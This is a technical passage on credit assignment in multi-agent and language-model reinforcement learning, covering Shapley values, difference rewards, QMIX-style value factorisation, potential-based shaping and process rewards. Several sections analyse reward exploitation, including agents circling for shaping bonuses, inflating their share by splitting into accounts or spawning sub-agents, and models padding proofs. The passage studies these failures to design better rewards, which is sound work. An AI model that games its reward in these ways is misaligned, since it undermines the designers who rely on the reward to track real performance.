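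With two agents, the only term that can cause an error is positive for complements, such as the car and the keys, and negative for substitutes, such as the two guards at one door. This is why the difference rewards added up to more than G in the first case and less in the second. Each guard's Shapley value is half the value of the protected door, since whichever guard arrives first gets all the credit.

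Whether a substitute should get any credit depends on what the score is for. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two people each have a left glove, a third has a right glove, and only a matched pair is worth anything. If a pair is worth 1, the Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, while the difference rewards are 0, 0 and 1. Somebody deciding whom to let go would want the difference rewards, although, as with the guards, the team can spare only one of the two people with left gloves.

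### Whether the scores need to add up to G

If each agent learns separately from its own score, the sum of the scores doesn't matter, because adding a constant to an agent's score doesn't change which of its actions is best. Difference rewards of 6, 6 and 3 can therefore give every agent the right incentive even though they add up to one more than the group's actual value.

The total of the scores matters if they are payments from a fixed budget, or if the designer trains networks to predict each agent's credit and needs the predictions to add up to the team's value. Some training methods discard the total. For example, subtracting an agent's average score and dividing by the spread gives the same result if the designer doubles every score.

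Wang and colleagues tested the efficiency requirement on teams in which the designer controls only some of the agents and the rest may behave in unfamiliar ways. In their Shapley Machine, an agent's reward is the team reward minus the part that the other agents' predicted values account for, and a penalty pushes all the predicted values to add up to the team's. Their Banzhaf Machine drops the requirement and gives each agent the full team reward. It is named after the Banzhaf value, which averages an agent's contributions with equal weight on every group. The agents' Banzhaf values need not add up to G.

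In a pursuit game and several StarCraft battles, the version with efficiency did better in most cases, sometimes only narrowly, and matched the other version in a few. When Wang and colleagues trained the agents alongside three types of teammate and tested them with two others, the version without efficiency did as well or better in most cases. The confidence intervals are wide. Neither method calculates the value of a smaller team, so these experiments test whether credits should sum to G and provide little evidence about the Shapley formula itself.

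### Raising a share while lowering G

A more serious problem with using a Shapley value as a training signal is that it need not be factored. Suppose a robot and its partner have to move furniture. The robot can lift one end of each piece, which works only if the partner lifts the other end, or use a trolley, which works almost as well alone. The partner can't move anything without the robot.

| Robot's choice | G with both | G with the robot alone | Robot's share | Partner's share |
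|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift one end | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Use the trolley | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

The robot's Shapley value is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds when it joins its partner. Switching from lifting to the trolley lowers G by 1 but raises the robot's Shapley value by 3.5, so a robot that learns from this value will choose the trolley. With difference rewards, it gets 10 for lifting and 9 for the trolley, so it correctly chooses lifting.

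This can happen because the share depends on teams that never do the job. If agent i changes its action, the groups without it keep the same value, so

change in φᵢ = Σ (weight of C)·(change in the value of C and i).

The full team is only one term in this sum, with a weight of 1/n. In a team of ten, 90% of the weight is on hypothetical smaller teams, where an agent can gain more than it loses in the full team.

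The problem cannot arise if the agent's ranking of its actions is the same in every group, because then all the changes in the sum have the same sign as the change in G. This holds when G is a sum over agents, in which case the Shapley value equals the difference reward. It can also hold when agents interact, as long as the interaction affects only how much better one action is than another, not which is better. A designer should be most careful where an agent can choose between relying on other agents and doing without them.

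Economists have compared Shapley shares with contribution scores in games where agents choose which resources to use. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) reports that an equilibrium always exists under Shapley shares, and that the best allocation is always an equilibrium under contribution scores.

Agents may still settle at a worse equilibrium. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) compares rules by how costly their worst equilibrium can be. In one setting, the best possible rule did 1.17 times better than Shapley shares and 1.45 times better than contribution scores, so Shapley shares gave a better guarantee than contribution scores. *Compensation Design* (2026) shows that if agents have private costs of taking part and payments must stay within a budget, Shapley sharing may leave no equilibrium in which each agent sticks to one choice.

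### The cost of the calculation

In a team of n agents, each agent's Shapley value averages over 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups, and scoring the whole team requires the value of all 2ⁿ groups. A team of three has 8 groups, and a team of ten has 1,024.

Designers usually estimate the average by sampling. They draw a random joining order, add the agents one at a time, and record how much each one changes G. Each order takes n evaluations of G and gives one contribution for every agent. These contributions always add up to the value of the full team, so the estimates satisfy efficiency even when designers sample very few orders.

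Shapley values estimated from a few random orders can still divide the total badly. In the example of the team worth 14, agent 1 adds between 4 and 7, depending on the order, with a standard deviation of about 1.25. After ten random orders, the estimate of its share has a standard error of 0.39, which is more than the gap between its Shapley value of 5.67 and its difference reward of 6. After a hundred orders, the standard error is 0.12. If G varies from run to run, as it does with language models, the designer needs even more samples.

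### Values for teams that never ran

Sampling reduces the number of groups to evaluate, but it is still hard to determine what each group would have achieved. For example, a database agent has nothing to look up without a planner. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying the full team's transcript up to the first message from an agent outside the group. The agents in the group then write new messages, while the others produce nothing or are replaced with a frozen reference model. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiments.

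The Shapley values add up to the full team's score minus the score of a team made up entirely of stand-ins, so the total depends on the choice of stand-in. If the real team scores 0.8 and a team of frozen models scores 0.6, the Shapley values add up to only 0.2. Yang and colleagues' statement that they add up to the whole score therefore holds only if the team of stand-ins scores 0.

In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace the extra runs with a learned critic, which estimates the values of sampled groups from past experience. They worry that errors in these estimates could leave some agents with too little reward for a long time, so they divide half of the team's value equally and the other half by Shapley value. In the team worth 14, the agents get 5.17, 5.17 and 3.67. The total is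 still 14, but an agent that contributes nothing now gets half of an equal share, so the method gives up the null-player axiom in return for steadier training.

### Two tests with language models

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared Shapley values with simpler ways of assigning credit. Three copies of GPT-5 played medical specialists who spent up to three rounds discussing patients with rare diseases. Without changing any model's weights, the system scored each message from 30 cases, turned the top-scoring quarter into short written hints, and gave the specialists relevant hints in later cases.

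The methods differed in how they divided the team's score among the specialists in each round. The naive method used ratings of the individual messages from a language model acting as judge. The difference method replaced a specialist's message with an empty one, or estimated the result of doing so. The Shapley method sampled joining orders. The table shows how often the correct disease appeared near the top of the team's final list:

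| Credit | Ranked first | In the top 3 | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 39% | 51% | 61% | 75% |
| Difference | 40% | 53% | 61% | 74% |
| Shapley | 35% | 49% | 59% | 75% |

Hu and colleagues found that Shapley credit tended to select hints about integrating colleagues' comments and maintaining consensus. These hints help a little in almost any group, while the inference that settles a diagnosis matters a great deal in a few groups and not at all in others, so averaging lowers its credit. Hu and colleagues also attribute the result to noise from sampling too few orders, but three specialists form only eight groups, so an exact calculation would have been practical.

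Difference rewards do not add up to G, but this did not affect the comparison. Before dividing the team's score, Hu and colleagues turned the credits into proportions with a formula that depends only on the gaps between agents. In the team worth 14, agents 1 and 2 are ahead of agent 3 by 3 under both methods, so the formula would give both methods the same proportions. With a benchmark of 2,185 cases, the five-point gap in first-place answers is probably not due to chance in the test itself, though the one-point gap between the naive and difference methods could easily be. However, all the hints came from 30 cases, and a different 30 might have produced a different ranking.

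The second test is about Shapley values mainly in name. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a single language model to play both a planner and the workers that carry out its subtasks with tools. The paper presents the full Shapley formula but then gives each worker

credit = (score of the run) − (score of the run with this worker masked),

where the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This is one comparison out of 2ⁿ⁻¹, and it is an ordinary difference reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes SHARP as sampling coalitions, which does not match this formula.

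The planner gets a constant times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as 0. Suppose a question requires three facts and the planner assigns one worker to find each. If the team answers correctly, every worker gets 1, so their average is 1. If the planner assigns two workers to each fact and all of them succeed, removing any one worker wouldn't change the result, so every worker's credit is 0, and so is the planner's. This term therefore favours plans without backups. SHARP also gives every agent the shared reward, which would counter that preference if backups made correct answers more common.

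SHARP averaged 32.56 points on four question-answering benchmarks, against 30.81 for the best earlier method, which used a shared reward. On MuSiQue, where each question takes several steps, the researchers also tested removing the credit for the planner, the workers or both. The score was 50.76 with both kinds of credit, 48.00 with worker credit only, 47.60 with planner credit only and 47.00 with neither. These results support adding difference rewards to a shared reward. No version used actual Shapley values, so the results don't show whether those would have done better or worse.

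After training, about 13% of the calls to workers had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. The paper suggests that much of the remaining tool use could be redundant or neutral. But a call may have a credit of 0 because the worker found nothing, because the team failed for another reason, or because two workers found the same essential fact. The Shapley formula would separate the last case from the others, but it would require more runs.

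### Copying and splitting

Yang and colleagues argue that Shapley values discourage copying, because a duplicate adds almost nothing, and sabotage, because it shrinks the total. The claim about sabotage holds for an agent that lowers the value of every group it joins, but not for the robot with the trolley, which shrinks the total and still takes a larger share.

The first claim holds for only some kinds of copying. An agent that repeats a colleague's message has nothing to repeat when the colleague is absent, so it adds nothing to any group and gets 0. But an agent that redoes the colleague's work could have done the job alone. If the job is worth 10, each of them gets 5, even though the second agent did not raise G.

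A participant can also gain by posing as several participants. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in markets for training data, where a buyer might pay each seller the Shapley value of their data. Suppose a model is worth 1 if it has the data of both sellers, A and B, and 0 otherwise. Each seller gets 1/2. If A splits the same data between two accounts, the model needs the data from all three accounts, so each account gets 1/3 and A collects 2/3.

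If n sellers are all essential and one of them splits into k accounts, that seller's payment grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). With two sellers, if A splits into ten accounts, A's payment rises from 0.50 to 0.91. Burnat and Davidson conclude that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and always make splitting unprofitable.

With difference rewards, A would get 1 for one account and 2 for two, an even larger gain than with Shapley values. With Banzhaf values, A would get 1/2 for one or two accounts and only 3/8 for three.

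Splitting one player into several doesn't always increase their combined Shapley value. In the glove example, the two people with left gloves get 1/3 between them because they compete to supply the same thing, whereas a single person holding both would get 1/2. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes a voter whose share of power rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after splitting into two, but falls to 1/6 after splitting into five.

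A cost for each account limits how many a seller will open. In the market with two essential sellers, A gains 1/6 from a second account, 1/12 from a third and 1/20 from a fourth. If each extra account costs 0.06, A will stop at three. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that can start sub-agents and collect their credit, though starting a sub-agent may cost very little.

Burnat and Davidson address this by grouping similar data into clusters and calculating shares for the clusters, so that copies earn nothing extra. In their tests on artificial data, sellers who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates multiplied their payments by 1.74 under ordinary Shapley values and by 0.96 with clustering. The method can be unfair to honest sellers whose data happen to be alike, and it does not catch a seller who divides a dataset into parts with nothing in common, as A did. Catching A requires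 evidence about who owns the accounts. The designer of an AI team often has that evidence and can treat an agent and all its sub-agents as one player.

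## Learning to split a team's value among its members

Difference rewards and Shapley values both depend on the value of G in situations that did not happen. Value factorisation instead trains a team from the shared reward alone. Neural networks learn a value for each action available to each agent, along with a rule that combines the values of the chosen actions to predict the team's return.

The main reason to split the prediction this way is that the agents have to act alone after training. In a simulator, the training program has access to the state of a whole warehouse and the actions of every robot in it. In the real warehouse, each robot may sense only what is near it and have no way to communicate with the others. A robot can't choose its action using a single network that predicts the return for every joint action (one action for each agent), because it doesn't know what the other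 robots observe or choose. There are also too many joint actions to compare, since ten robots with ten actions each have ten billion.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe problems with two simpler approaches. If each agent learns separately from the shared reward, much of that reward depends on teammates it cannot see, who are still learning themselves. If one network controls all the agents, an agent may learn to do nothing, because once its partner has learned something useful, its own experiments mostly get in the way and lower the team's reward.

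### When the best individual actions form the best joint action

Let Q(a₁, …, aₙ) be the return the team can expect from a joint action, and let Qᵢ(aᵢ) be the value that agent i's network gives to its own action, based only on what that agent has seen and done. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, defined the individual-global-max condition, which requires that

best joint action under Q = (best a₁ under Q₁, …, best aₙ under Qₙ).

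If this holds, the agents can find the team's best joint action by each picking the action with its own highest value. Ten agents with ten actions each then need to compare only 100 numbers.

The condition also makes training cheaper. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) gives the typical training loss as the squared difference between Q for the actions the team took and the target

r + γ·(highest Q in the next situation),

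where r is the shared reward for the step. Without the condition, finding that highest Q could mean searching all ten billion joint actions at every step.

The condition concerns only the best action, so it is quite weak. In a one-step task with a single best joint action, where every agent can see the whole situation, suitable values always exist, because each agent could give 1 to its part of the best joint action and 0 to everything else. The condition can fail when agents see different things. Suppose two agents should both press the button that matches the colour of a light, but only the first can see the light. The second agent's values can't change with the colour, so they can't always rank the right button highest.

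### A plain sum

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced, use the simplest rule:

Q = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ).

A sum is highest when each term is highest, so the condition always holds for the predicted Q. But it may not hold for the real Q, because the team's real value isn't always a sum of one value per agent.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out how the sum divides the shared reward. In a one-step task where the agents choose independently during training, the best-fitting values are

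Qᵢ(aᵢ) = (average return when agent i chose aᵢ) − ((n − 1)/n)·(average return overall),

apart from constants that cancel across the team. The paper calls this an implicit form of counterfactual credit assignment. The gap between two of an agent's values is the average change in the return from switching between those actions. Unlike a difference reward, it averages over everything the teammates did in training.

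A small game from Son and colleagues shows how this average can mislead. Two agents each choose A, B or C. The team gets 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. When both agents choose at random, the average return is (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 for an agent that chooses A and −12/3 = −4 for one that chooses B or C. Subtracting half the overall average of −4.44 gives each agent a value of −5.33 + 2.22 = −3.11 for A and −4 + 2.22 = −1.78 for B or C, even though the team does best when both choose A.

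| Joint action | Real payoff | Best-fitting sum |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.22 |
| One chooses A | −12 | −4.89 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.56 |

The best joint action has the lowest prediction. Both agents avoid A, and the team settles for 0.

More data of the same kind wouldn't improve these predictions, because they are the best a sum can make even with unlimited data. As in the two-button task, a sum must give (A, A) and (B, B) the same combined total as (A, B) and (B, A), but the real payoffs add up to 8 for the first pair and −24 for the second. Garrido-Merchán shows that if A and B are the only actions, every sum is off by at least 8 on at least one of the four payoffs.

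Inaccurate predictions can still lead to the right choice. With only A and B, the best-fitting sum predicts 0 when both agents choose A, −4 when one does and −8 when neither does. Every prediction is off by 8, but the agents correctly choose A. They switch to the wrong action only when the game also includes C, which has the same payoffs as B.

The difference is how often the partner chooses A. If the partner chooses A with probability p, the average reward is 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 for choosing A and −12p for choosing B, so A looks better only if p is above 3/8. A partner choosing at random between two actions gives p = 1/2, but one choosing at random among three gives p = 1/3, which is just too low. A different mix of data could therefore help. But ordinary training tends to make the problem worse, because agents that already prefer B try A only occasionally. If p falls to 0.05, the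 average reward is −11 for A and −0.6 for B.

### Any increasing combination

QMIX replaces the sum with a combination that never falls when an agent's value rises. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compute it with a small "mixing" network whose weights cannot be negative. A second network sets those weights based on the full state of the world, so the same individual values can combine differently in different situations. The agents don't need either network after training.

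An increasing combination can represent complements such as the car and its keys. If each item has a value of 1 when present and 0 when absent, the mixing network has to turn a total of 0 or 1 into 0, and a total of 2 into 5.

Rashid and colleagues use a two-step game to show how an inaccurate value prediction can lead a team to a worse choice. The first agent chooses between two rooms. In the first room, the team gets 7 whatever it does. In the second, it gets 0 if both agents choose A, 1 if only one chooses B, and 8 if both choose B. After 5,000 episodes of random play, VDN predicted about 6.5 for the best joint action in the second room, so it chose the first room and got 7, even though it would have chosen the right actions in the second. QMIX predicted 8, so it chose the second room and got 8.

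QMIX still requires each agent to rank its own actions in the same order whatever its teammates do. This requirement is weak separability, with agents as the parts. The game with three actions violates it, because A is better than B if the partner chooses A (a payoff of 8 rather than −12) and worse if the partner chooses B (−12 rather than 0). When Son and colleagues trained QMIX on random play, it predicted about −8 for all five joint actions that include A and about 0 for the other four. The −8 is the average of one payoff of 8 and four of −12. These predictions are much closer to the real payoffs than VDN's, but the agents still avoid A and get 0.

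### Representing the remaining cases

QTRAN uses separate networks for predicting the team's value and choosing its actions. One network predicts Q for joint actions without restrictions. The agents' own values only have to satisfy two requirements (a further term corrects for what the agents cannot see):

- For the joint action made up of the agents' favourite actions, their values add up to Q.
- For every other joint action, their values add up to at least Q.

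Together, these conditions guarantee that the agents maximise Q when each picks its own highest-valued action. For any other joint action, Q is at most the sum of the agents' values for it. That sum is at most the sum for their highest-valued actions, which equals Q for those actions.

In the game with three actions, QTRAN learned values for A of 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to 8.00, and both agents chose A. The sum was badly wrong for other pairs of actions. It was as high as 6.13 when only one agent chose A, although the team would get −12. These errors do no harm because each agent uses its values only to pick its highest-valued action.

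QTRAN would have to check every joint action to enforce the requirements exactly. Instead, it penalises violations only on the joint actions it samples, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, instead build the condition into the combination itself. Let Vᵢ be the value of agent i's favourite action. In simplified form, the team's value is

Q = Σ Vᵢ + Σ λᵢ(a)·[Qᵢ(aᵢ) − Vᵢ],

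where every λᵢ is positive and may depend on the whole joint action a. The terms in brackets are zero when the agents choose their favourites and negative for other actions, so no other joint action can have a higher Q. But the size of the drop is adjustable. In the example, suppose each agent's value is 4 for A and 3 for B or C. When both choose A, Q is 8. If only one does, a λ of 20 for the other agent gives 8 − 20 = −12. If neither does, a λ of 4 for each gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. All nine predictions are then exact.

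The QPLEX paper reports that this form can represent any Q that meets the individual-global-max condition. Training may still not find the best joint action, because the agents have to try it together before the network can learn that it is good.

### Evidence from games

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-agent tasks in small grid worlds, with ten runs of each method on each task. In one task, the agents fetched objects and brought them back, sometimes through a single narrow corridor. Versions that used the sum performed much better than either a central controller or agents that learned separately from the shared reward. But even with the sum, an agent could become lazy in the task with one corridor unless the two agents shared network weights.

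Son and colleagues chose tasks in which partial cooperation is penalized. Two or four predators hunted prey on a grid, and the team received a reward of 1 if at least two caught a prey together but lost up to 1.5 if one caught it alone. With a penalty of 0.5, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all learned to hunt. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. One version of QTRAN improved even at the highest penalty, but the other never reached a positive score.

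The best-known comparison uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Rashid and colleagues introduced to test QMIX. It has 14 battles against the game's built-in AI, with up to 27 learning agents, each controlling one unit and seeing only nearby units. The researchers ran each method five times and measured how often it won. QMIX had the highest average win rate and exceeded 95% in all five easy battles. Only QMIX made real progress in any of the five hardest battles, and it did so in just two. VDN, QMIX and independent learners did significantly better than COMA.

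QTRAN can represent more team value functions than QMIX, but it did poorly in the three battles where the researchers tested it, barely beating independent learners. In one battle between two large armies, independent learners trained only on the shared reward won easily while every other method struggled, so a simple shared reward can be the better choice even with 24 agents.

The researchers also examined why QMIX beat VDN. In the battles they inspected, the rule QMIX had learned for combining the agents' values was almost always close to a weighted sum. A version of QMIX that could learn only weighted sums did almost as well, provided its mixing network had two layers, which made it easier to train. Access to the full state during training also helped. So most of QMIX's advantage on this benchmark came from better training and better information, and the results give little reason to think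 these battles require a rule more general than a weighted sum.

These methods and the benchmark are still in use. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes value factorisation as a powerful group of methods for complex team tasks. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that existing methods still struggle to reach the best joint action. It proposes factorising the value in several rounds, each of which must improve on the previous round's joint action. The paper reports better results than leading factorisation methods on one-step games, predator-prey tasks and StarCraft II.

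### What an agent's value means

Training does not require Qᵢ to represent agent i's share of the credit, though Sunehag and colleagues found some support for that interpretation in the fetching task. Each agent's value generally rose before that agent picked up or delivered an object, even though the whole team received the reward. Rashid and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, Qᵢ does not estimate an expected return.

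With a plain sum, adding 100 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 100 from all of another's changes no prediction or choice. In the game with three actions, QTRAN's requirements allow the two agents' values for action A to be 4 and 4, or 6 and 2, with 0 for every other action. The agents have identical roles, so values of 6 and 2 cannot mean that one contributed three times as much as the other. QMIX leaves even more freedom, because the mixing network can undo any change to an agent's values that keeps them in the same order.

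*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN as assigning credit according to how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return. They can predict the return even when the agent does nothing to cause it. Suppose an idle robot by the exit sees another robot approaching with a parcel worth 10. The idle robot's difference reward would be 0, but training might give it a value of 5 for every action, because what it sees is a reliable sign that the reward is coming.

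The values have a clearer meaning when each agent has its own reward. They then estimate the components of the return that come from local rewards. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these values from those that methods like VDN and QMIX learn by splitting a prediction of one global reward, though the literature sometimes calls both "factored value functions". With VDN or QMIX, a designer who wants to know which robot the team could do without still has to estimate how the team would perform without each one.

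## Scoring steps by the progress they make toward an outcome

When the parts are one agent's steps, a designer can add small rewards along the way so that the agent learns something before it first reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward for the part of each lap that led towards the goal and was not penalised for the part that led away.

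### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Adding rewards of this kind is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns a bonus of

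F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to a final state s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer gives all final states a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change where it started, so the bonuses shift every policy's return by the same amount and don't change which policy is best. Similarly, difference rewards are factored because they subtract something the agent cannot affect.

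As an example, suppose states A, B and C form a loop, and the agent can leave the loop from C to reach the goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 and every other step costs 1. The designer could pay 3 for each step forward, from A to B and from B to C, or could use potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C. Without discounting, the returns are as follows:

| Route from A | No bonus | 3 for each step forward | Potentials |
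|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 98 | 104 | 98 |
| One lap, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Ten laps, then the goal | 68 | 134 | 68 |

With the simple bonus, each lap earns 6 and loses 3, so the agent does best by circling forever. With potentials, the two forward steps still earn 3 each, but the step from C back to A loses 6, so a lap earns no net bonus.

The γ in the formula makes the discounted bonuses for a lap cancel out. If γ is 0.9, the bonuses are 2.7, 2.4 and −6, and their discounted sum is 2.7 + 2.16 − 4.86 = 0. If the bonus were Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ, the discounted sum would be 3 + 2.7 − 4.86 = 0.84, so the agent would again earn a bonus for circling.

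Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal.

The ideal potential of a state is the return the best policy would get from that state, but a designer who knew this would have little need to train the agent. Rough estimates are often easy to find. Klassen describes a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time, so a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a version where the agent has to collect flags in order, the potential rises with each flag.

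Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with these bonuses learns in the same way as an agent that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The bonuses therefore give the agent a head start and leave its goal unchanged. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based bonuses than with standard ones, but that their size needed less careful tuning.

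### Two ways to score a line of reasoning

When a language model solves a maths problem, an outcome reward scores the finished answer and a process reward scores each step, often a single line. The process reward can rate each step in isolation, based on whether it looks correct and relevant. It can also measure progress, which is how much the step changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer.

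A step's correctness often doesn't match the progress it makes. Restating the question is correct but makes no progress, while a clumsy or even mistaken step may make progress if it leads the model to an approach that works.

Progress scores use the chance of success as a potential, so each line's score is the change in that chance. If the chance starts at 0.5, the scores add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when the answer is right and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 when it is wrong, however many lines the answer has. A model therefore can't raise the total by adding lines that make no progress.

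*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates the chance of success at a point in the text by having the model continue from there several times. If two of eight continuations succeed when started just before a line, and six of eight succeed when started just after it, the line scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. C3 later applied the same idea to messages in a team of models. Both methods' estimates are noisy but correct on average.

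The usual alternative is a critic, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the critic in PPO, a standard training algorithm, was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. They also found that most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success. In one example, a single step contained the key insight, and after that step the model always solved the problem.

The researchers trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems, using the same number of training answers for every method. VinePPO did better than PPO and group-relative training. Its extra continuations generally made each round of training slower, but it matched the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the total running time.

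### Whose chance of success

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that adding a model's own progress scores to its outcome reward would not change the direction of the training update, because standard training already estimates how much each step improves on what the model usually does. They therefore measure progress by the chance that a different model, called the prover, would succeed from the same point.

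The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If one attempt has a chance p of success, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For a line that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, the progress scores are as follows:

| Attempts (K) | Prover's chance before | Prover's chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
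| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A prover with 100 attempts succeeds whether or not the model wrote the helpful line, and a very weak prover almost always fails either way, so neither one's success rate shows that the line helped. Setlur and colleagues found that the most useful provers of this type had more than one attempt but not too many, and that a prover weaker than the model could still improve the model.

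A network called a process advantage verifier learns to predict the prover's progress. Each step's score is then

(model's own chance of success after the step) + α·(prover's progress),

where α sets how much the progress counts. The second term is useful when a search program can keep only a few unfinished solutions. A solution that was already promising may still look good after a step that lowered its chance by 0.05, while a less promising one has just gained 0.20. Going by the chance alone can discard the second, even though it is improving.

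Setlur and colleagues tested this with models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With the same amount of computation, search guided by the verifiers was over 8 percentage points more accurate than choosing among finished answers with a model that predicts whether they are correct. Training with the verifiers raised accuracy by over 6 points and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training with outcome rewards alone. The saving in computation is harder to judge because training the verifiers also requires generating solutions and continuations.

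This method draws on potential-based shaping but doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In shaping, the potentials cancel because a step's value includes all the later bonuses. Here, each step gets only its own progress. Suppose the model would have a 0.3 chance of success after line X and the prover would have 0.8, while after line Y their chances would be 0.4 and 0.5. If α is 1, X scores 0.2 higher than Y, although the model currently does better after Y. Favoring X may help if the model later learns to finish what the prover can finish, but it may never do so.

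### Adding up the steps or taking the worst

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied process rewards that rate whether each step is correct. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had judged individual steps of maths solutions, and then used its ratings to train language models. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by the sum of the rewards from that step on. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If the ratings are r₁, …, rₙ, the value of step t is

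min(r_t, …, rₙ) if t is the worst step or comes before it, and 0 if t comes after it.

In a four-line proof whose third line is wrong, the fourth line still gets a good rating if it follows correctly from the third. The last column shows the progress scores for such a proof if the model's chance of success was 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the first line, 0.7 after the second, and 0 after the third and fourth.

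| Line | Rating | Sum from here on | PURE's value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2, correct | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| 3, wrong | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 4, follows from line 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

With sums, every line of this invalid proof has a positive value, including the wrong one. The model can also raise the total by padding the proof. An opening line that restates the problem and gets a rating of 0.8 raises the total from 1.8 to 2.6, while a valid four-line proof with a rating of 0.5 for each line totals only 2. With the minimum, the invalid proof scores −0.6, padded or not, and the valid one scores 0.5.

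A proof is only as good as its worst line, so G should take the form of a minimum over lines rather than a sum. But the minimum also penalises the two correct lines because an error came after them, whereas the progress scores attribute the error to line 3. Estimating progress takes many continuations, though, while PURE needs only one rating for each line.

PURE doesn't need a new training algorithm. It multiplies each rating by a weight,

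exp(−rᵢ/T) ÷ [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)],

and then adds up the results as usual. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest rating. With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the weighted ratings in the example are almost exactly 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.

A real answer that was wrong shows the effect. It had three lines of planning followed by six lines of solution. Summing gave the first line a value of 2.54, while PURE gave it −0.14. Training on sums therefore made planning more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

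On a 7-billion-parameter maths model, training with sums collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to around 30, compared with 39.5 before any training. Adding outcome rewards for some of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Training with the minimum stayed stable for over 200 steps. The table gives the average scores from the best checkpoint of each run, with the minimum used for all process rewards:

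| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Process rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

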